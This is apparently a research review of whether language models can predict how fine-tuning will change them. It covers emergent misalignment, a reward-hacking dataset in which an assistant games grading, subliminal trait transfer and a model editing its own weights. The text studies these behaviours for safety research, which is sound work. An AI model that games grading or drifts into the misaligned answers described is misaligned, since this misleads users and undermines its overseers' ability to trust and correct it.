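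The side effects that were hardest to predict were also the least likely to transfer to other models. Of the datasets whose effect the multiple-choice auditors predicted correctly, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that every auditor missed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a test where general knowledge is not enough. However, some datasets did not produce their side effect again when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. Some of the original effects may have been flukes, which auditors could not have predicted and which would not transfer, so flukes could explain part of the gap.

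### What the target's activations reveal

The predictions so far used text and logs. Researchers who have a model's weights can also run it on the training data before fine-tuning and use its activations to predict the result. This might work because a layer's gradient depends on its incoming activations as well as on the error signal. For one token of the training example, let a and δ be the activations and error signal, and let a′ and δ′ be the corresponding quantities for whatever one measures on a test prompt. If the layer multiplies its activations by a matrix of weights, its contribution to the change is

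Δf ≈ −η (δ · δ′)(a · a′)

If the two sets of activations are orthogonal (a · a′ = 0), training on the example does not change the test result through this layer. If they are similar, the size and direction of the change depend on the error signals, which a forward pass does not compute.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a related measure to predict emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They had 12 combinations of model and dataset, with data such as insecure code and bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations on the training prompts and averaged them to find a centre. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from it:

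distance = 1 − cosine similarity with the centre

After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil each answer to the test prompts was. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the prompts near the training data had not already been drawing much worse answers.

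The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable single answers are. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest. For three of the four main datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so the distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model. This was not clearly a problem for insecure code.

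The result also covers only which questions will bring out bad behaviour in a fine-tuned model, not which of several models will become most misaligned. Some of the same information is visible in the text. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. An outsider could take the format into account without seeing any activations.

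In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) predicted something closer to a general change in character. They fine-tuned four models to follow one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how this changed each model's support for 66 values. A model that sides with a value in 60% of conflicts before training and 80% afterwards has closed half of the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. A negative score means that the model's support fell.

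The researchers then looked for a measure of similarity between two values that would predict how much training on one would affect the other. Comparing written descriptions of the values barely worked, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing examples of behaviour that followed or violated each value worked better, and the best activation-based methods did better still, at 0.45. One of these methods subtracts a model's average activations on responses that oppose a value from its average activations on responses that support it. Any similarity measure was limited to a correlation of about 0.89 because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect caution more than training on caution affects honesty.

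Most of this information does not seem to be specific to one model. Liu and colleagues compared activation-based similarities from different models and training methods and found an average correlation of 0.84. An outside model could therefore represent similar relationships between values, and might use them to forecast the target's update. A direct test would be to predict one model's changes from its own activations and then from another model's. If both predictions were equally accurate, the activations would contain information about fine-tuning in general but little that is unique to the target.

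A target model might contain information specific to itself but be unable to report it, in which case it might forecast no better than an outsider. The researchers ran a model on many texts, stored the activations, and used separate software to average and compare them. To write a forecast, a model would have to make a similar comparison within its own computation and then express the result in words. This may be possible, because a prompt can contain both training examples and test questions, and a transformer can combine information from different parts of its prompt, but neither study tested this.

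### Which updates suit a test of self-knowledge

A suitable update has to be hard for outsiders to predict, but some outcomes are hard for everyone to predict. The failing runs may be an example, if chance factors such as data order caused some of the failures. The response to the update also has to differ between models and be much the same when researchers repeat the training.

The following invented results show the difference. Each cell gives the change in how often a model misbehaves, in percentage points, for two runs with different seeds:

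| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | +10, +11 | +9, +10 | +11, +10 |
| Film reviews | +12, +1 | −3, +9 | +6, −2 |
| Travel questions | +12, +11 | −3, −2 | +6, +7 |

Everyday advice affects all three models alike, so anyone who knows the result for B can predict it for A. The film reviews produce large differences between the models, but those differences change with the seed. Only the travel questions produce a stable difference that self-knowledge could help predict. Researchers should still check whether size or starting behaviour explains that difference, since every forecaster can see both in the prompt.

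Loss curves are a poor choice by these standards. Curve fitting already predicts them well, and in the first set of small models that Zhao and colleagues trained, the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of just 0.006. Side effects on behaviour look more promising, especially those that auditors missed and that appeared in some models but not others. Some behaviours vary more between models than others. In the collection by Ye and colleagues, 85% of the datasets that produced a nineteenth-century persona affected all five other models, compared with 55% of the datasets for drunk driving. Before using any dataset from the collection, a researcher would need to train each model on it several more times to rule out flukes.

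The way researchers identify hard cases can also bias the comparison. Suppose they keep only datasets for which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to predict the effect on a target, then use those same forecasts as cross-forecasts in the main comparison. This would create an artificial self-advantage, because the datasets were selected for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and not for the target's.

A pilot study that uses only measured changes avoids this. Researchers can keep the datasets where the other models' average change predicts the target's change poorly but repeated runs agree. The same procedure would work for single gradient steps. None of these studies measured how well outsiders can predict the effects of those steps.

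## Self-forecasts that have been tested

Researchers have rarely asked a model to forecast its own fine-tuning and then trained it to see whether it was right. The largest such test is part of AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark Chen and colleagues published in September 2026. The models did no better than guessing, but the experiment can't show whether they lack self-knowledge or are just weak forecasters. Models did better in two smaller projects, though general forecasting ability, rather than self-knowledge, could explain those results.

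### What the forecasters had to predict

Ten of the benchmark's 32 datasets each teach one kind of failure in one subject. In the reward-hacking dataset, for example, students say how someone will grade their work, and the assistant games the grading at the expense of substance. Six datasets contain only correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary training conversations, and in most of these up to half the examples show a failure.

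Each forecast is about one combination of target, dataset and failure. To count as having *emerged*, a failure must increase significantly and by more than the target's usual drift. Chen and colleagues check significance with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes on the individual questions by size (p < 0.05). To allow for drift, they require the average increase to exceed a floor:

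τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that six harmless fine-tuning runs cause in the same model for the same failure. The researchers choose the multiplier K separately for each model so that on average no more than 5% of held-out harmless cases exceed the floor.

Suppose harmless training raises one model's sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. The floor is then 1.3 points, so a dataset that raises sycophancy by 1 point does not count. In a steadier model, where the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, the floor is 0.3 points, so the same increase can count.

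The 426 test cases pair nine held-out datasets with the five most capable targets (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1). The failure emerged in 95 of them. Forecasters that needed training learned from the 12 weaker models and other datasets, much as a developer might use experience with older models to forecast a new one.

### How the self-forecasts compared

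For the self-forecasts, Chen and colleagues gave each target the prompt they had written for outside forecasters and asked for a single probability. Together, the five targets' forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers also gave the prompt to 17 frontier models, whose scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The main results were:

| Forecaster | Extra help | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
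| The target itself | None | 0.448 |
| Frontier models | None | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model | None | 0.553 |
| Inkling | Training on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models | Results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four numerical signals | 0.785 |
| Decomposed forecaster | The same signals, combined by a trained formula | 0.801 |

Even strong models did poorly on this task. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol could predict from a description which of two small training runs would end with the lower loss. It estimated that one change would raise the loss by 0.098 on average, and the actual increase was 0.116. But on a version of the alignment test in which half the failures emerged, it was right 48.8% of the time, so being able to predict how a code change affects the loss evidently doesn't make a model good at forecasting misalignment.

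The three frontier models that received results from weaker models had scored between 0.57 and 0.64 without them. The results were in a table showing how the same dataset had changed each weaker model's rate of the failure. Results from one weaker model produced most of the improvement, and including more than about seven did not help further.

The decomposed forecaster splits the problem into four signals. One is the failure's *base rate*, meaning how often it emerged in the training cases. Another is the target's own rate of the failure before fine-tuning. For the other two, GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure. The score for the failure in question is one signal, and the highest score for any failure is the other. A logistic regression then combines them:

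z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, α is the base rate, γ the score for the failure in question, B the highest score and b the target's starting rate. All four are in standard deviations from their average. If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. Raising both dataset scores by one standard deviation increases it to 48%, while raising the target's starting rate by the same amount lowers it to 10%. The starting rate is the only signal that depends on the target, so the forecasts of the best method in the benchmark depend much more on the dataset than on the individual model.

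### What the score of 0.448 can show

A score below 0.5 suggests that the self-forecasters tended to give higher probabilities to cases where the failure didn't emerge, but chance could easily explain it. With 95 cases where the failure emerged and 331 where it didn't, the AUROC of a random guesser has a standard error of about 0.034. The self-forecasters' score was only about one and a half standard errors below 0.5. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but many share a model or dataset, so the uncertainty is greater.

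Chen and colleagues point out that the targets are weaker than the outside forecasters, so the low score may reflect the general difficulty of forecasting rather than poor introspection. To separate these explanations, they would need to have the five targets forecast one another, which the methods they describe don't include. If GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 on itself and 0.40 on the other four, while they scored 0.40 on GPT-4.1, it would show a self-advantage despite scoring below chance. If all the scores were about 0.45, there would be no sign of a self-advantage.

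The prompt also never states that the target is forecasting itself. A target might still work out which model the prompt describes, because a list of example capability scores names four of the five targets. But to recognize itself, it would also have to know its own name, which the experiment doesn't test.

The answer format may also have made the forecasts worse. The prompt requires a probability with no commentary, so a model without a separate reasoning mode could not work through the problem first. A bare number may also be a poor way to elicit a model's knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models that saw only a description of the situations did better when they chose which of two would bring out more of a behaviour (a correlation of +0.22) than when they gave rates (+0.04). A target might likewise do better if researchers asked it which of two datasets would make it more sycophantic.

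The prompt template may have misled the targets by repeatedly drawing attention to their starting rates. In the test cases, the starting rate was a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.410 when used alone. A self-forecaster that relied on it in the same way would also have scored below 0.5. This explanation is a guess, and researchers could test it by removing the rate from the prompt and seeing how the forecasts change.

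#### Combining five different forecasters

Pooling creates another problem, particularly for the self-forecasts. AUROC compares all the probabilities as if they were on one scale. When GPT-5.6 Sol is the forecaster, it produces the probabilities for all 426 cases. The self-forecasts come from five models, and 20% from a model that tends to give low probabilities may mean the same as 60% from one that tends to give higher ones.

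Here is an example with two self-forecasters and eight cases:

| Forecaster | Cases where the failure emerged | Cases where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20%, 20%, 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 60%, 60%, 60% |

Each model ranks its own cases perfectly, so each has an AUROC of 1. When we pool the cases, we compare each of the four where the failure emerged with each of the four where it did not, which makes 16 pairs. Each of A's 20% forecasts is higher than only the 10% forecast, giving three correct pairs. B's 70% forecast is higher than all four forecasts for cases where the failure did not emerge, giving four more. Pooling therefore lowers the AUROC to 7/16, or 0.44.

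Pooling doesn't always lower the score this much. It does in the example because A has more failures than B but gives lower probabilities. If the model with more failures also gave higher probabilities, pooling would raise the score. If how high the models' probabilities ran were unrelated to how often their failures emerged, pooling would usually just bring the score closer to 0.5.

The five targets seem to differ in how easily fine-tuning changes them. In a separate experiment with 1,000 ordinary conversations, training raised the average failure rate by about 1.3 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and Nemotron, but by no more than 0.02 in Qwen3.6-27B. Pooling the targets could therefore raise or lower the AUROC, depending on which targets gave the highest probabilities. Calculating AUROC for each target separately and averaging the five scores would show whether it does, without any new forecasts.

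### How much self-knowledge could add

Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the variation in outcomes gives a rough limit on what a self-forecaster could contribute. The type of failure accounted for 0.08 of the variation, the dataset for 0.33, the model for 0.19, and everything else, including noise, for 0.40. The shares for the dataset and the model also include effects on particular failures, such as one model's tendency to become sycophantic.

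An outsider can learn about the first two by reading the data and studying other models. To learn about the model's share, the outsider needs to see how the target responded to earlier fine-tuning. Without earlier runs, self-knowledge could explain at most 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.59 of the variation beyond what the outsider could explain, and with many earlier runs the limit would fall to 0.40.

Random noise lowers the real limit. Suppose a failure would emerge in a fraction q of repeated training runs. Two runs then give different labels with probability 2q(1 − q), and noise contributes half of that, q(1 − q), to the variance. So if repeating all the training changed 10% of the labels, noise would contribute 0.05. Failures emerged in about 25% of the training cases, which makes the total variance about 0.185, so noise would account for 27% of it. Most of that 27% would fall in the remaining 0.40.

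If 15% of the labels changed, the noise would be as large as the whole 0.40, and there might be almost nothing left for a model to know about its own response to a particular dataset. The actual figure is unknown. When Chen and colleagues simulated new answers, 2% of the test labels changed, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variance, but training the models again could change many more labels. Repeating even a few dozen of the runs would give a much better idea of whether this benchmark can reveal self-knowledge.

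No method in the benchmark has captured much of what is specific to each model. Among cases that share a dataset, a forecaster that uses only the failure's base rate has an average AUROC of 0.824. Adding the target's starting rate increases this to 0.841, and reading the dataset doesn't improve it further. Chen and colleagues think better information about the target is the clearest way to improve their forecasts. A model's own forecast could be one source of that information. To test this, they could add the self-forecast to the regression as a fifth signal, then replace it with another target's forecast.

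### Predicting how one trait affects another

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a weak positive result with a different kind of question. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3 Super 120B whether fine-tuning on one behavioural tendency would increase, decrease or not change another. Two of the three models are also test targets in AlignmentForecastBench.

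The researchers asked each question in three ways. They asked it directly, and they asked it after having the model reflect on the idea that fine-tuning changes which persona a model adopts. In the third version, they replaced the names and definitions of the tendencies with five training examples for each. The models could reason freely before answering, and the researchers scored an increase as +1, no change as 0 and a decrease as −1.

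They then averaged a model's 15 answers for each pair of tendencies and counted any average between −0.33 and +0.33 as a prediction of no change. For example, eight answers of "increase", five of "no change" and two of "decrease" average 6/15 = 0.40, which counts as a prediction of an increase. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between these averages and the measured changes was 0.23.

The positive correlation is better than nothing, but a forecaster could get one from the meanings of the words alone. For example, training any model to flatter people will presumably also make it more agreeable. The researchers also asked Claude to predict the changes and looked at how fine-tuning had changed other models, which are useful comparisons. However, they scored Claude's predictions on training that strengthened or weakened a tendency, and the other models' results only on training that strengthened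 it.

Claude is also a very different forecaster from a model with nine billion parameters. It might do better than Qwen just because it is more capable, or worse because it misunderstands how small models behave. A fairer test would have Qwen and Nemotron forecast each other's changes as well as their own. The researchers have already trained both models, so this would require only some extra prompts.

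The correlation of 0.23 and the AUROC of 0.448 are compatible because they come from different tests. Qwen had to predict only the direction of a change, not whether it would pass a threshold, and it could reason first and give 15 answers. Any of these differences could have helped it. Asking the same models both kinds of question about the same training runs would show how much the format matters.

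### Training a model on the results of its own fine-tuning

Models may need practice before they can forecast their own training. An Anthropic Fellows project, part of a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, tried to provide it. The project was a preliminary study of whether a model can learn to answer questions like "what will happen if I am trained on examples like these?" It produced the training labels in three steps:

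1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one dataset, such as slightly harmful career advice.
2. Ask the fine-tuned copy a question from another area, such as how much to invest. It might reply "Go all-in on the stock market."
3. Show the original model some of the career advice followed by the investment question, and train it to give the fine-tuned copy's reply.

Putting the examples in a prompt usually isn't enough to produce this reply. According to the project team, emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when a model only reads the same examples. An untrained model might read several pieces of bad career advice and still refuse to give bad financial advice. The third step teaches the model to answer as if it had been fine-tuned on those examples.

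In the main experiment, the team used 100 areas of advice and set aside half for testing. Pairing each dataset from the other 50 areas with questions from each of those areas gave 2,500 combinations for training. The remaining 7,500 combinations included a new dataset, new questions or both. Another language model rated how evil the predicted and actual answers were, from 0 to 100, and the team measured the typical difference between the two ratings.

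They compared the trained forecaster with three baselines. The first was the original model, which saw the examples but had no forecasting practice. For the second, they shuffled real answers from the fine-tuned copies among all the datasets but kept them matched to the area of the question. This baseline reflects how fine-tuned models usually answer questions about an area such as finance, but not which dataset a particular copy trained on. For the third, they kept the answers matched to the dataset and shuffled them among the question areas. To beat both shuffled baselines, a forecaster has to use the dataset and the question together.

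The method failed with Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The second baseline was already almost perfect, which means the choice of dataset made very little difference to the answers and left hardly anything to forecast. With Qwen-3-4B, which is eight times as large, the trained forecaster beat all three baselines on every type of new combination. This result is good evidence that a model can learn to predict some of the effects of its own fine-tuning.

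Anyone who notices that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others can predict most of the results of the bad-advice experiment. The team therefore tried a second set of datasets about trivial beliefs and preferences, such as a favourite dinner or a dream job, and the method also did fairly well on these with Qwen3-14B. But the effects were still somewhat predictable. For example, a model trained to say it wants to be an artist became more likely to say it handles stress with creative activities.

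One example shows what a more surprising effect might look like. The team fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Russia. Before fine-tuning, the model answered Ukraine when asked which country suffers most from aggression, and Russia when asked for an aggressive country. Afterwards, it answered Poland and "German". The trained forecaster predicted Belgium and Montenegro.

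The team then looked for effects that people could not predict at all. They tried to reproduce nine published cases of strange generalization and built new datasets around historical figures, political and literary personas, and personality traits. None of these produced a surprising effect in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The team suspects the models were too small, since the published cases used much larger ones. The collection that Ye and colleagues released may help, because it includes surprising side effects in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

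#### The missing second model

The three baselines test whether the forecaster uses both the dataset and the question, but not whether it helps to be the model that will be fine-tuned. Testing that requires a second forecaster, built from a different model and trained on the same 2,500 combinations to predict the same fine-tuned copies. If Llama could predict Qwen's answers as well as Qwen could, both would have learned how Qwen responds to fine-tuning from the forecast training, and Qwen's own weights would have given it no advantage.

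The team expected the method to work partly because they thought models already had some ability to introspect, so training would only need to encourage them to use it. The results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the simpler one that 2,500 examples are enough for any capable model to learn the pattern. Adding one outside forecaster would require no new labels. A full comparison in both directions would also require training the second model on all 100 datasets to get its answers after fine-tuning.

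The project's forecasts are imitations of an answer and don't describe how the training would change the model. The team thinks a model trained in this way could learn to answer plain-language questions about training it has only read a description of, but leaves this for later work.

### Reports on training that has already happened

Some experiments that resemble self-forecasting test whether a model can describe changes that fine-tuning has already made. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes *introspection adapters*, small sets of extra weights that help a fine-tuned model explain how its training changed it. Researchers train one adapter on many fine-tuned models whose changes they know, then attach it to another fine-tuned model and ask, for example, "How did your behavior change after finetuning?" That model answers with the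 change already in its weights, whereas a forecaster has to answer before fine-tuning, using only the training data and its present weights.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, come closer to a forecast. They trained a small language model to complete tasks in a simulated zoo, such as growing a plant and feeding it to a baby animal. About 80% of the tasks were impossible, so the model would waste most of its practice if it chose them at random. MAGELLAN directs practice towards tasks on which the model's chance of success is changing fastest. This quantity is called *learning progress*, and ideally it would measure future improvement:

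future progress = P(t + k) − P(t)

Here P(t) is the chance of success after t attempts, and k is the number of further attempts. Future success is not available to measure, so Gaven and colleagues use the size of the recent change instead:

estimated progress = |P(t) − P(t − N)|

MAGELLAN estimates how well the model can do a task now and how well it could do it a short time ago, and assumes that recent progress will continue. N sets how far back the comparison goes. Recent progress can differ a lot from future progress. If a model's chance of success on a task has just risen from 60% to 95%, its estimated progress is 35 points, but it can improve by at most 5 more.

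On new tasks, MAGELLAN's estimates of the model's chance of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for a method that relied on human experts to group the tasks. Among methods that didn't use such groups, only MAGELLAN enabled the model to master every type of task. But its estimates come from a separate adapter and a small added network, and the model itself never generates a prediction as text. The adapter and network learn from a record of the model's recent successes and failures.

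An outside model could also learn from that record, but Gaven and colleagues did not include one among their baselines. They did test how much the estimator should share with the model it assessed. The model mastered all the task types when the estimator had its own adapter, but it never mastered raising carnivores in the versions where the two shared an adapter. The best results thus came from an estimator that started as the same language model but had its own trained weights. This gives little reason to think that the estimates were accurate because the estimator had access to the acting model's current weights.

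## What could produce a self-advantage, and how to tell the causes apart

Suppose each of five models forecasts the effects of fine-tuning on all five, and the average AUROC is 0.70 when models forecast their own updates and 0.64 when they forecast each other's. This gap could have at least five causes. The models' training data may have included descriptions of them, or the models may have information about their own current behavior. The gap may also arise because each model is more similar to itself than to the others. Seeing the training examples in the prompt may change a model's behavior much as training on them would. Finally, the models may have some information about their own weights or gradients. Several of these causes could operate at once.

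### Facts from training documents

A model's training data may contain facts about it. Developers often teach a model its name and maker, and published documents may report how earlier versions responded to fine-tuning. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that models' self-descriptions come mostly from texts about AI assistants in general, and notes that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Documents about a particular model probably matter less, because most appear after its developers have collected the training data.

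If documents cause the self-advantage, it should be larger for well-known datasets, such as insecure code, than for new ones. It should also shrink when the prompt leaves out the target's name, or when outsiders receive the same documents. But researchers can rarely find every relevant document, so a cleaner test uses versions of a model that no document describes.

To test whether a model's forecasts depend on its own weights or only on documents it was trained on, researchers can copy the model several times and add small random numbers to each copy's weights. The copies were all trained on the same documents and receive the same prompt, and each makes one forecast per dataset. The researchers then fine-tune every copy and score each forecast against every copy's result. Suppose a dataset raises sycophancy by 5 points in the original model and by 3, 4, 6 and 7 points in four copies. The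 documents could at best lead every copy to forecast 5. If the copies that change more also forecast more, their forecasts must depend on the random changes to their weights.

The random changes must be large enough that the copies respond differently, but small enough that the copies can still forecast. Single gradient steps suit this test best because they involve so little noise.

Some evidence suggests that models can detect random disturbances in their own processing. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one sentence of a text and asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. All eight models they tested could identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and they were not just picking the least probable sentence. However, the models could compare the disturbed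 sentence with undisturbed ones, whereas a change to the weights affects every sentence. A model that noticed such a change also wouldn't know from that how it will respond to training.

### Knowledge of present behaviour

A model may also know how it behaves now, and its current behavior can partly predict the effect of training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on neutral data changed how likely models were to name certain animals. The change was strongly related to how likely the model was to name the animal before fine-tuning.

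Giving every forecaster the target's starting rates removes much of this advantage, but those rates can omit how close the target is to changing its answers. Suppose researchers record only each model's most likely answer, and models A and B both choose the aligned answer to every test question. A gives the misaligned answer a probability of 45%, and B gives it 5%. Training that multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer by 1.65 raises these probabilities to 57% and 8%, so only A's answers change. Both models had a starting rate of zero, but A might have been able to detect that it was close to changing its answers.

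Researchers can test whether a self-advantage comes from knowledge of the target's present behaviour by giving every forecaster the target's probabilities for each test question. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from that knowledge. They can also compare forecasts for different datasets while keeping the target and the failure fixed. The starting probabilities are the same for every dataset, so a model cannot use them alone to predict which of two datasets would make it more sycophantic.

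### Similarity between models

A critic of *Looking Inward* compared its main result with ordinary regression. Suppose we split some data randomly into halves A and B, and fit a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The linear model from A may well agree more with the linear model from B than with either logistic model, but this wouldn't show that linear regression can introspect. Perhaps Llama also predicts Llama well because similar functions give similar answers.

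The researchers replied that a self-advantage is not automatic. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less accurately than Llama did, and GPT-4 was only slightly better than other models at predicting itself. The 2024 preprint includes one further comparison with an outside model, on whether Llama would give way to hints or follow-up questions. After training, Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%. Llama should have been more accurate than GPT-4o if similarity always produced an advantage.

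Another critic suggested that fine-tuning had taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". The models would then be answering "what is the second letter of the next country?", which takes two steps of reasoning but no introspection. The researchers agreed that those words may not matter. They still regarded the result as introspection, because the answer doesn't follow from the training data and a second model could not learn to predict it from thousands of examples.

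By this point the dispute was largely about what to call introspection. The reply shows that similarity alone is not enough, since a model also has to learn to use its own answer, but it does not show that a close relative would have done worse. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position, accepting that models predict themselves better and attributing this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. However, it sees no evidence that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

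Similarity between models should help less with forecasts of training. Two regression lines can coincide even if one was fit to 10 data points and the other to 1,000. A new point will usually move the first line much more, but you can't tell from their predictions which line is which. Two language models that give similar answers may likewise change in different ways when trained on the same dataset.

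As with present behaviour, the test is to add sibling models as forecasters. These could range from a copy with slightly altered weights to a model from the same family with different initial weights, with the target's base or instruction-tuned version in between.

This test is limited because an exact copy of the target has the same weights and would always forecast as well as the target, even if the forecasts depended on those weights. A more useful measure is how quickly accuracy falls as the forecaster becomes less like the target. If accuracy drops with a slightly altered copy, the forecasts depend on fine details of the weights. If it drops only outside the target's model family, they depend on something the whole family shares.

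### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues proposed self-simulation as a possible mechanism for their result. A model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" might first work out that it would continue with "Fuji", then take the second letter, all in one forward pass. They had no direct evidence of these steps, but the idea fits the models' failures on long outputs.

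To forecast an update this way, a model would have to simulate the answer it would give after training. The training examples in the prompt could help, because language models change their answers in response to examples in a prompt, and this change may resemble the effect of training on those examples. A model with 100 flattering replies in its prompt may become more likely to flatter, and could report this tendency as its forecast without needing any representation of its weights.

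The method fails where reading and training have different effects. The Anthropic Fellows team, for instance, reported that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not after a model merely reads the examples. Researchers can use such differences by asking the target the test questions with the training examples in its prompt, then comparing its answers with those of the trained model. These invented results, in percentage points, show what to look for:

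| Dataset | Change after reading | Change after training | Forecast by self-simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reviews | +6 | +5 | About +6 |
| Insecure code | 0 | +8 | About 0 |
| Theatrical dialogue | +7 | +1 | About +7 |

A self-simulating model would be right about the reviews and wrong about the other two datasets, while a model that knew enough about its gradients could be right about all three. If self-simulation fully explains the self-advantage, another model that sees the answers the target gives after reading the data should forecast about as well as the target.

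Researchers can also withhold the training examples and give every forecaster only a description, such as "5,000 restaurant reviews, mostly positive". All forecasters lose information, so researchers should check whether the self-advantage shrinks. If it does not, the target was not relying on its reaction to the exact examples. However, a description can also shift a model's answers, and a model that reasons in writing could make up its own examples and react to those. In at least one version of the test, forecasters should therefore answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first.

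Withholding the fine-tuning examples cannot show whether a self-advantage comes from self-simulation or from information about gradients. A model would have to process an example either to simulate itself or to learn anything about the example's exact gradient.

### Information about weights or gradients

To separate these two causes, researchers need to ask for forecasts of a quantity that depends on the model's weights but barely shows in its behaviour. One candidate is the *gradient norm* of a single layer, which is the length of the part of the gradient for that layer's weights. Simulating its own answers would do little to help a model predict this number.

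For one token and a layer that multiplies its activations by a matrix of weights,

gradient norm = ‖a‖ × ‖δ‖

Again, a is the layer's incoming activations and δ is its error signal, and the bars stand for length. If ‖a‖ is 5 and ‖δ‖ is 0.2, the norm is 5 × 0.2 = 1. A forward pass gives ‖a‖ but not ‖δ‖.

Other models could partly guess which examples produce larger gradients in the target, because examples with a higher loss usually do. A fairer test would use pairs of examples with the same length and loss, and have each model predict which has the larger gradient norm in the target at, say, layer 12. Without training on this task, the models would probably do no better than chance, so researchers would need to train both the target and the other models on many labelled pairs.

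Even then, a model's activations may respond to the data without the model having any information about its gradients. Researchers should therefore check how well ‖a‖ alone predicts the answers. If the target predicts them no better than ‖a‖ does, it has shown access only to its activations.

#### Different weights, same behaviour

A model that runs only forward passes cannot always predict its gradients, because different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ outputs six times the input whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. A small gradient step on the same example changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second. The step therefore changes the second model's output nearly three times as much, although the two models' outputs were identical before it.

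In a transformer's attention layer, researchers can double the weights that produce the "values" and halve the output weights that follow without changing the probability the model gives to any text. The original and altered models would make the same forecasts, because a forecast is an output, but they would respond differently to ordinary gradient descent. At least one of them would therefore be wrong about exactly how fine-tuning would change it.

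Such a pair is a useful check on an experiment. If the forecasts seem to distinguish the two versions, information must be reaching the forecasters some other way, perhaps through the prompt.

#### Reading the weights as data

A model that can open its own weight files can learn about itself by inspecting them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters inspected a damaged copy of itself by comparing the largest weight with the typical weight in each of many matrices. It found the fault and wrote a short program that raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%. The undamaged model's accuracy was 58.5%.

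If a model forecasts its own fine-tuning well by analyzing its weight files, that is not evidence of privileged access, because another model with the same files and tools could try the same method. A forecasting test should therefore give the target's weight files to every forecaster or to none.

### Subliminal learning as a test case

Most datasets contain clues that any careful reader could use. In subliminal learning, however, the data contain no reference to the trait the model picks up. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes the original finding by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those sequences. The student also came to prefer owls if it had the same base model as the teacher, but not if, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

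Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. If a student and teacher start from the same weights, then under certain other conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction that matches the teacher's. The numbers therefore have an effect on one model that they may not have on another.

Later work found that this difference is large but not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia and OLMo models on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the animal than every control student, and by how much:

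| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared initial weights are not strictly necessary, because the probability still rose by 61.1 points in one run where both the initial weights and the data order differed.

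A forecasting test could use eight teachers made from each of two base models, A and B, with each of the eight preferring a different animal. Forecasters would read the numbers from one teacher and choose the animal that training on them would make more popular with a given target. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Suppose A and B each forecast better than the other when they are the target themselves. Documents and starting preferences would be unlikely to explain this, because a model couldn't use either to work out which animal goes with which numbers.

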